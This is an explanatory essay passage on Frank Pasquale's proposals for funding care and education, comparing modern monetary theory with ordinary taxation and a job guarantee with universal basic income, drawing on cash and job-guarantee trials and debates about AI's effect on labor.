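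The government already sets much of this pay indirectly. Medicaid pays for 68% of the $313 billion that Americans spend each year on care at home and in the community. PHI attributes much of the recent rise in wages to state and federal money, particularly during the pandemic. It expects the budget law of July 2025 to reverse this trend by limiting what states can spend. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would cut federal Medicaid spending by roughly $900 billion over ten years. Its largest cuts are scheduled to begin in 2027 and 2028, so the 2024 wage figures do not reflect them. Meanwhile, PHI projects 681,000 additional home care jobs by 2034.

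Raising home care workers' pay would be fairly cheap. If they work an average of 1,500 hours a year, an extra $5 an hour for all 3.2 million of them would cost about $24 billion, or less than 0.1% of GDP. The expensive part of Pasquale's plan is paying for the billions of hours of care that families now provide for free.

### How modern monetary theory would pay for it

Howard (2021), in *Main Themes in Chapters 7 and 8*, lists the topics of the "paying for it" part of the political economy chapter in Pasquale's book as tax policy, basic income, and public finance with modern monetary theory (MMT). MMT is the view that inflation and real resources, not debt, limit what a government can spend in its own currency. Pasquale told Money on the Left that the theory was "enormously empowering", because he no longer had to find money in one place before spending it in another. He would tax mainly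 to reduce inequality.

Modern monetary theory (MMT) holds that the federal government creates dollars by spending them and does not need to collect them first. Suppose Congress votes $10 billion for home care. The Treasury instructs the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to pay the care agencies. The Fed adds $10 billion to the accounts that the agencies' banks hold with it, and the banks add the same amount to the agencies' accounts. When people pay taxes, the Fed subtracts the money from their banks' accounts, and the banks subtract it from theirs. According to MMT, taxes give people a reason to want dollars and keep total spending within what the economy can produce, while selling bonds mostly helps to control interest rates.

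American law is stricter than this, because the Treasury needs a positive balance at the Fed before it pays, and the Fed may not buy bonds directly from the Treasury. MMT economists reply that Congress made these rules and can change them, and that the two institutions already coordinate closely enough for the payments to go through.

Public spending causes inflation when the government tries to buy more than is available. If there are unemployed aides, the $10 billion puts them to work and output rises. If every qualified aide already has a job, the money can only attract them from other employers by raising wages, which pushes up prices. Human services reach this limit early because they consist mostly of labor and nurses take years to train, however much MMT allows the government to spend.

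Pasquale wants governments to work out where inflation is happening and whether it does harm. He doesn't mind, for example, if Fabergé eggs get more expensive. According to Chappe, Pasquale suggests in his book that governments restrain inflation through taxation, bank regulation, and measures to deter asset bubbles in particular sectors.

The tax on the rich that Pasquale prefers is poorly suited to restraining inflation. Taxes do that by making people spend less, but the rich pay much of an extra tax out of savings. If they cut their spending by 30 cents for each dollar of tax, a $100 billion tax would free only $30 billion worth of labor and materials for care. A tax on ordinary households would free more but do less to reduce inequality.

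MMT also applies only to governments that issue a currency. American states don't, yet they share the cost of Medicaid and, with local governments, pay for most public schooling. One of the podcast's hosts said that health and education are among the few budgets Louisiana can cut in hard times. The federal government would have to take over much of this spending to protect it in the way Pasquale describes.

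### Chappe's review and the inflation that followed

Raphaele Chappe, an economist at Drew University, reviewed the book in May 2021 and mostly agreed with it. She thought Pasquale made a compelling case that corporations and engineers should not decide alone how society uses AI. She praised the chapter on political economy for debunking both the dream of full automation and the fear of a cost disease. To support the chapter, she added her own Keynesian argument that if the owners of machines collect most of the income, the economy comes to depend on what rich people buy, and demand eventually falls short.

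Chappe's doubts were about the money. Governments and companies already had large debts after the pandemic. If inflation and interest rates rose, some borrowers might become insolvent, and raising rates further, the usual remedy for inflation, would make the debts even more expensive. Chappe concluded that such weaknesses could limit public finance "on the scale needed". She credited Pasquale with admitting that MMT makes inflation, including how to measure it, the central problem, and with not claiming to have settled the matter. She also shared his wish for non-economists to have a say about money.

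Events soon tested these worries. American inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, and the Fed raised its interest rate from near zero to above 5%. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after higher rates cut the value of its bonds. The federal government's net interest bill rose from about $350 billion in 2021 to about $880 billion in 2024. But there was no general solvency crisis, and the government made its payments without trouble.

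Most mainstream economists had already rejected MMT. In a 2019 University of Chicago poll, none of the prominent economists who answered agreed that countries borrowing in their own currency should not worry about deficits. MMT's supporters protested that they didn't believe this either, since deficits can cause inflation. Gregory Mankiw of Harvard made a more precise objection in *A Skeptic's Guide to Modern Monetary Theory* (2020). He argued that the new money ends up as bank deposits at the Fed, which has to pay interest on them, so the government is in effect still borrowing. If the Fed stopped paying interest, banks would lend more and inflation would rise. Other critics doubt that Congress would raise taxes quickly enough to stop inflation. Most countries leave inflation control to a central bank for the same reason.

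Critics of MMT see the inflation of 2021 to 2023 as proof against the theory. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, had warned in February 2021 that the $1.9 trillion relief package was too large. Economists at the San Francisco Fed later estimated that pandemic relief may have added about three percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. MMT economists such as Stephanie Kelton blame broken supply chains and energy prices. They point out that inflation fell in 2023 without a rise in unemployment, and that Congress had ignored their advice to check a bill's effect on inflation before passing it. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, neither of whom supports MMT, found in 2023 that energy prices, food prices and shortages had caused most of the early surge, and that the tight job market mattered more later.

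The supply explanation therefore has good support, though it doesn't rule out relief spending as a contributing cause. The episode fits MMT's claim that inflation, rather than lenders' refusal to lend, limits US government spending. But it is poor evidence for the theory's tools for controlling inflation, because Congress passed no broad tax increase and the Fed fought inflation by raising interest rates.

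### Paying with ordinary taxes

Pasquale's plan doesn't need MMT. In his 2014 article, he complained that campaigners against the deficit rarely mention taxing the wealthiest at 1950s rates, and he treated the fortunes of the wealthiest as an ordinary source of funds for health care. At full employment, taxing to raise money and taxing to prevent inflation also have much the same effect, because either way other people have to consume less so that more workers can provide care.

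The first step is affordable. De Henau and Himmelweit put public spending on care services at 0.9% of GDP in the United States and 4.8% in Sweden, so matching Sweden would cost the United States about 4% of GDP, before counting any extra tax revenue from the new jobs. If the richest 1% of Americans receive a fifth of GDP as income, which is a generous assumption, raising their average tax rate by 20 percentage points would cover the whole amount, provided they avoided none of the increase.

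That source would then be largely used up, and universal college would still need funding. Costs would also keep rising. Official projections show health spending alone growing by 2.6% of GDP between 2024 and 2034. Most households would eventually have to pay more.

Households could pay a larger share of their income in taxes for care and education and still get richer, as in Baumol's projection for health care. Suppose these taxes take 20% of a household's income, and over 35 years its income doubles while the share rises to 35%. For every $100 it earned at the start, the household had $80 left after these taxes. It now earns $200 and has $130 left, which is 63% more. This requires wages to keep up with the economy, which AI may prevent. It also requires politicians to ask for a higher tax rate every few years, partly to pay for the same hours of teaching and nursing as before.

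## Why Pasquale prefers a job guarantee to a basic income

If AI holds wages down, many households will need support as well as services. A universal basic income (UBI) would give everyone a regular cash payment, with no work requirement or means test. A job guarantee would give anyone who wants one a public job at a set wage. Pasquale cautiously leans toward the job guarantee.

According to Chappe, Pasquale is sympathetic to UBI, which could secure people's basic subsistence, give workers a sense of purpose and stimulate the economy. But he writes that it "runs into practical difficulties quickly". A badly planned UBI could cause inflation, and it could weaken the state by replacing public services. He thinks a federal job guarantee like the one the economist Pavlina Tcherneva proposes might avoid these dangers.

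Pasquale's interest in jobs is partly personal. He told Money on the Left that steel plants laid off his father, who went on to deliver pizzas and work in convenience stores. In the same interview, he praised Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's picture of a future in which a job guarantee has produced good trains and beautiful public gardens, and called it more grounded than the visions of professional futurists. He also told the poet Lawrence Joseph, in Commonweal, that policymakers should stop worrying about AI taking jobs and start supporting "flows of funds that value human labor", a description that fits a job guarantee better than a UBI.

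### How Tcherneva's job guarantee works

*The Job Guarantee* (Tcherneva, 2018) proposes a wage of $15 an hour, or $31,200 a year for full-time work, plus health insurance, childcare and other benefits worth another 20%. The federal government would pay, while local governments and nonprofits would hire the workers. Someone who lost a job would go to the local employment office and choose from work that nearby schools, nursing homes or environmental groups had already proposed. The Department of Labor would fund a project only if it was useful, employed unemployed people and displaced no existing workers.

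Because the wage stays the same, enrollment rises when the economy weakens and falls when it recovers. Suppose a warehouse that pays $18 an hour closes in a recession. Its workers can move to guaranteed jobs at $15. They keep most of their income, so they continue to spend in local shops, which prevents some further layoffs. When another employer offers $18, they leave, and federal spending falls. Tcherneva calls this a buffer stock, by analogy with programs that buy surplus crops when prices are low and sell them when prices are high.

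She expected 11 to 16 million people to enroll at first, and enrollment to settle later at between 2% and 10% of the labor force. Argentina's Plan Jefes, which followed the same model, employed 13% of the labor force and shrank as the economy recovered.

In practice, the offer would be as much a minimum wage as a jobs program, because few people would take a private job at $11 an hour if they could get $15 and health insurance. CityLab (2018) reported a Brookings estimate that a $15 guarantee could affect up to 44 million people who already had jobs and up to 5.9 million unemployed people.

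### What the two schemes cost

For example, a basic income of $1,000 a month for 260 million adults would cost $3.12 trillion a year. Ten million full-time jobs at $15 an hour would cost $312 billion in wages, a tenth as much. But the jobs would cost more than this, and the basic income less.

Tcherneva adds benefits and then another 25% for materials and administration, which brings the cost to $46,800 per full-time job, or $468 billion for ten million jobs. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Guaranteed Jobs* (2018) criticized a similar plan that would have cost $543 billion for 10.7 million jobs, or about $51,000 each. Tcherneva estimates that employing 11 to 16 million people would cost 1.3% to 2.4% of GDP, so she must be assuming that many of them work part time. If they all worked full time, the cost would have been roughly 2.5% to 3.6% of GDP in 2018. Lower spending on unemployment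 insurance and other benefits would offset some of that.

With a UBI, the government takes much of the money back in tax. Suppose half of the 260 million adults earn $20,000 a year and half earn $100,000, and a flat income tax of 20% pays for the whole scheme.

| Per adult (illustrative) | Lower-paid half | Higher-paid half |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| UBI | +$12,000 | +$12,000 |
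| New tax | −$4,000 | −$20,000 |
| Net change | +$8,000 | −$8,000 |

Only $1.04 trillion, a third of the gross cost, moves from higher-paid to lower-paid people. The rest goes back to the people who paid it. The tax still does some harm because everyone keeps 20 cents less of each extra dollar they earn. The economist Daron Acemoglu bases much of his case against UBI on this point. Robeyns (2019), in *How to debate universal basic income*, quotes his warning that the extra taxes "would impose massive distortionary costs on the economy".

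Tyson and Mendonca (2018) thought a job guarantee was no more feasible than a UBI under federal budget limits. In these examples, though, ten million jobs cost less than half of the UBI's net transfer, and the public also gets the work.

A job guarantee would cost less than a UBI partly because it would exclude many people a UBI would pay, such as those who are retired, too ill to work or at home with small children. But an unemployed person who can work full time would get 2.6 times as much from a guaranteed job as from a UBI.

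### Pasquale's objections to UBI

The practical difficulties of a UBI mostly concern taxes. Paying out the money is easy, and a University of Liverpool paper written during the pandemic listed simple administration as one of UBI's attractions. The US government sent cash to most households within weeks in the spring of 2020. A job guarantee is much harder to run, because officials have to find millions of useful jobs close to where unemployed people live. Social Europe's *The political economy fallouts of universal basic income schemes* cites the economist Thomas Palley, who doubts that the public sector has the managers to make such jobs productive and thinks that a UBI may be more viable. Unless Pasquale means the tax increase, his objection about practical difficulties counts more against the job guarantee he prefers.

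Whether a UBI causes inflation depends on how the government pays for it. Creating $3.12 trillion a year without new taxes would raise people's incomes by about a tenth of GDP without increasing what the economy can produce. A tax-funded UBI would raise spending far less. In the example above, if the lower-paid half spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and the higher-paid half cut their spending by 60 cents for each dollar they lose, total spending rises by about $310 billion, or 1% of GDP. A slightly higher tax rate could offset that increase. Pasquale's objection is therefore valid for an unfunded UBI, and he raises it only against a poorly planned one.

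Tcherneva (2024), in *The Job Guarantee*, presents her scheme as modern monetary theory's way to combine full employment with stable prices. It hires people no other employer is bidding for, and it shrinks in a boom. That reasoning holds for the unemployed but is weaker for the 44 million people who already have jobs, because their employers might raise prices to cover higher pay. The Levy Economics Institute (2018), where Tcherneva works, estimated that 15 million guaranteed jobs would raise inflation by 0.74 percentage points at its peak, and by much less later. That increase is modest, but the estimate comes from the plan's supporters.

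The worry about public services has a basis in UBI's history. In *Beyond Redistribution*, Liu traces the most common American version to Milton Friedman's negative income tax, which Friedman designed as an alternative to paternalistic welfare, and notes that some libertarians would replace the whole welfare state with one payment. UBI's supporters on the left reply, correctly, that it can be added to existing services. But Polychroniou reports in *Backing for Universal Basic Income Is Growing* that the economist Nancy Folbre thinks the obstacles to a fully progressive version are enormous, given the balance of power between capital and labor.

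Cash is also a poor substitute for some services, even when the payment is generous. A year in an American nursing home can cost more than $100,000. A payment of $12,000 a year would cover little of that, and people who don't need a nursing home would get the same amount. Equal payments can't handle that kind of risk the way insurance does. This is the best reason for Pasquale to put services before cash, but it doesn't favor a job guarantee, which can't pay for a nursing home either. Politicians could misuse a job guarantee too, by refusing welfare to anyone who turns down a guaranteed job. Tcherneva's design rules this out, but a later government could change the design.

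Liu adds an objection close to Pasquale's wider concerns. A UBI compensates workers after companies have decided what to automate, but gives them no say in the decision. It might encourage companies to automate faster, since the state would look after the people they lay off. A job guarantee doesn't give workers a say either, but both policies give them some bargaining power by making it easier to quit.

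### What trials of cash and jobs have found

OpenResearch, a nonprofit with ties to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, ran the largest recent American trial of cash payments. King's College London's *From innovation to inequality* lists Altman among the AI leaders who support UBI. From 2020 to 2023, the trial followed 3,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. A randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison.

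In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) reported that the larger payment reduced employment by two percentage points and work by about 1.3 hours a week, or about eight days a year. Recipients' other income fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the comparison group, or 12 cents for each dollar they received. They used most of the extra time for leisure and did not end up in better jobs. Their stress fell in the first year, but the improvement faded.

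Recipients didn't stop working, though a permanent payment might change their plans more than a three-year one. The trial can't test Pasquale's objections, because a thousand people spread over two states are too few to move prices, none of them paid a new tax, and no government cut services in response.

The job guarantee pilot took place in Gramatneusiedl, a small Austrian town that includes Marienthal, where sociologists did a famous study of mass unemployment in the 1930s. From October 2020, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for a year or more. Participation was voluntary and began with about two months of training. Some then took subsidized jobs with private employers, while others worked for a new social enterprise.

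Kasy and Lehner (2023), in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly assigned about 60 people to start the program either in October or the following February, and compared the two groups before the second one began. The early starters had higher incomes and more economic security. They also had more structured days, more social contact and a stronger sense of being valued, though their physical health was no better. Long-term unemployment in Gramatneusiedl almost disappeared compared with similar towns. The program cost about €30,000 per person a year, roughly the same as the employment service's estimate of what a year of unemployment costs the public.

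These are impressive results for people whom employers had passed over, but the randomized comparison covered only a few months. Employment staff could also fit jobs to individuals, which would be hard to do for ten million people.

The American and Austrian trials helped different groups, so they can't show whether a job does more good than the same amount of cash. Hussam and colleagues (2022) tested that directly in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* by giving Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh either paid work or a similar sum without work. The work improved the refugees' mental health considerably more than the cash did, and two-thirds of the workers said they would keep working for a week without pay. The result supports Pasquale's view that jobs provide more than income, although a refugee camp where most people are barred from working is a special case.

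### If AI makes labor nearly worthless

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks societies should prepare to separate income from work. In *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Pethokoukis (2022) asked him whether people would always have something worth selling, as poor countries do when they trade with rich ones. Korinek answered that they would, but that there is no guarantee they would earn enough to live on. Once AI can do all human work, wages may fall below what a person needs. In a paper with Megan Juelfs, he recommended a universal basic income and argued that governments should encourage work only if it has benefits beyond the pay, such as social connections or political stability, or if people underrate what work does for them.

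If AI makes an hour of someone's labor worth $3, a guaranteed job at $15 an hour includes a $12 subsidy that the person gets only by turning up. For the same net cost, the government could pay the $12 and let the person stay at home. The job is better only if working is good for people, or if the work is worth more than its market price.

Korinek doubts the first of these. He calls the idea of work as a source of meaning "largely a social construct" that arose because people had to work to survive, and points out that most people gave up farming without regretting it. The gains in Gramatneusiedl suggest otherwise for now, but the participants lived in a society that expects adults to work. Unemployment may hurt less where hardly anyone has a job.

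Care is the obvious example of work worth more than the market pays. The 30 billion hours a year that Americans spend looking after elderly relatives and friends equal about 14 million full-time jobs, close to the top of Tcherneva's enrollment estimate. Many families would rather keep providing some of this care themselves, and many unemployed people would make poor carers. Even so, a shortage of useful work is a long way off, unless people come to accept machines in care jobs.

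The cost comparison would change if AI displaced workers on a large scale. At $46,800 a job, a guarantee would cost more than the UBI's gross cost if it employed more than about 67 million people, roughly 40% of the American labor force. Michael A. Lewis, who supports UBI, asks what a guaranteed job would mean if automation leaves fewer jobs for people. One answer is to share out the remaining work through a shorter working week. The law professor Cynthia Estlund discusses this option alongside UBI and the job guarantee in an interview with NYU Law.

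So far, AI has done nothing like this to employment. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect on the US labor market, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026). Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not whole jobs. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects jobs to change radically but argues that no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) recommends targeted measures over sweeping ones, which counts against both a job guarantee and a basic income.

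These points don't refute Korinek, whose argument concerns AI that can do everything people do. But they give the job guarantee an advantage while the outcome is uncertain, because its enrollment grows only if people need the jobs, whereas a UBI costs the same whether AI displaces ten million workers or none. If labor loses most of its value, Korinek's case for income without work becomes much stronger, though its supporters would still have to get it enacted. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income", but an article on the Economic Security Project's website replies that nothing guarantees the owners of AI will share the wealth.

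### Why care needs permanent staff

The buffer stock causes a problem for the services Pasquale cares about most. Suppose a county staffs its home care with 1,000 guaranteed workers during a recession, and 600 of them leave for better pay when the economy recovers. The county's elderly residents still need help washing and dressing. Pasquale also wants home health care to become a profession, which requires people to train for it and stay.

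Tcherneva's 2018 plan dealt with this by keeping guaranteed workers in supporting roles. They would shadow teachers and nurses, or run after-school activities that could continue when workers left. A school that needed its new aides permanently would move them onto its regular payroll. This protects the pupils, but the lasting jobs in care and teaching then come from ordinary public budgets, not the guarantee.

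In *After the Wreckage*, Tcherneva (2026) drops her earlier view that the program should be as small as possible and says that the buffer stock idea "was useful but is no longer sufficient". The program's first goal is now to fill gaps in care, schools and other public services at every skill level, with proper training, pay and certification. Its second is to offer a job on the spot to anyone who wants one. She accepts that this leaves no clear line between guaranteed jobs and the rest of the public sector.

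The 2026 plan suits Pasquale much better than the 2018 version, but it loses some of that version's advantages. Trained nurses on permanent contracts don't leave the payroll in a boom, so spending no longer falls then. The government also has to compete with hospitals for nurses, which pushes up wages. The 2018 estimates of cost and inflation therefore don't apply to the 2026 plan.

A basic job guarantee could still help care indirectly. Tcherneva now gives $20 an hour as an example of a wage floor, well above the 2024 median of $16.77 for home care workers. Home care agencies would have to match it or lose their staff, and Medicaid would have to cover much of the increase.
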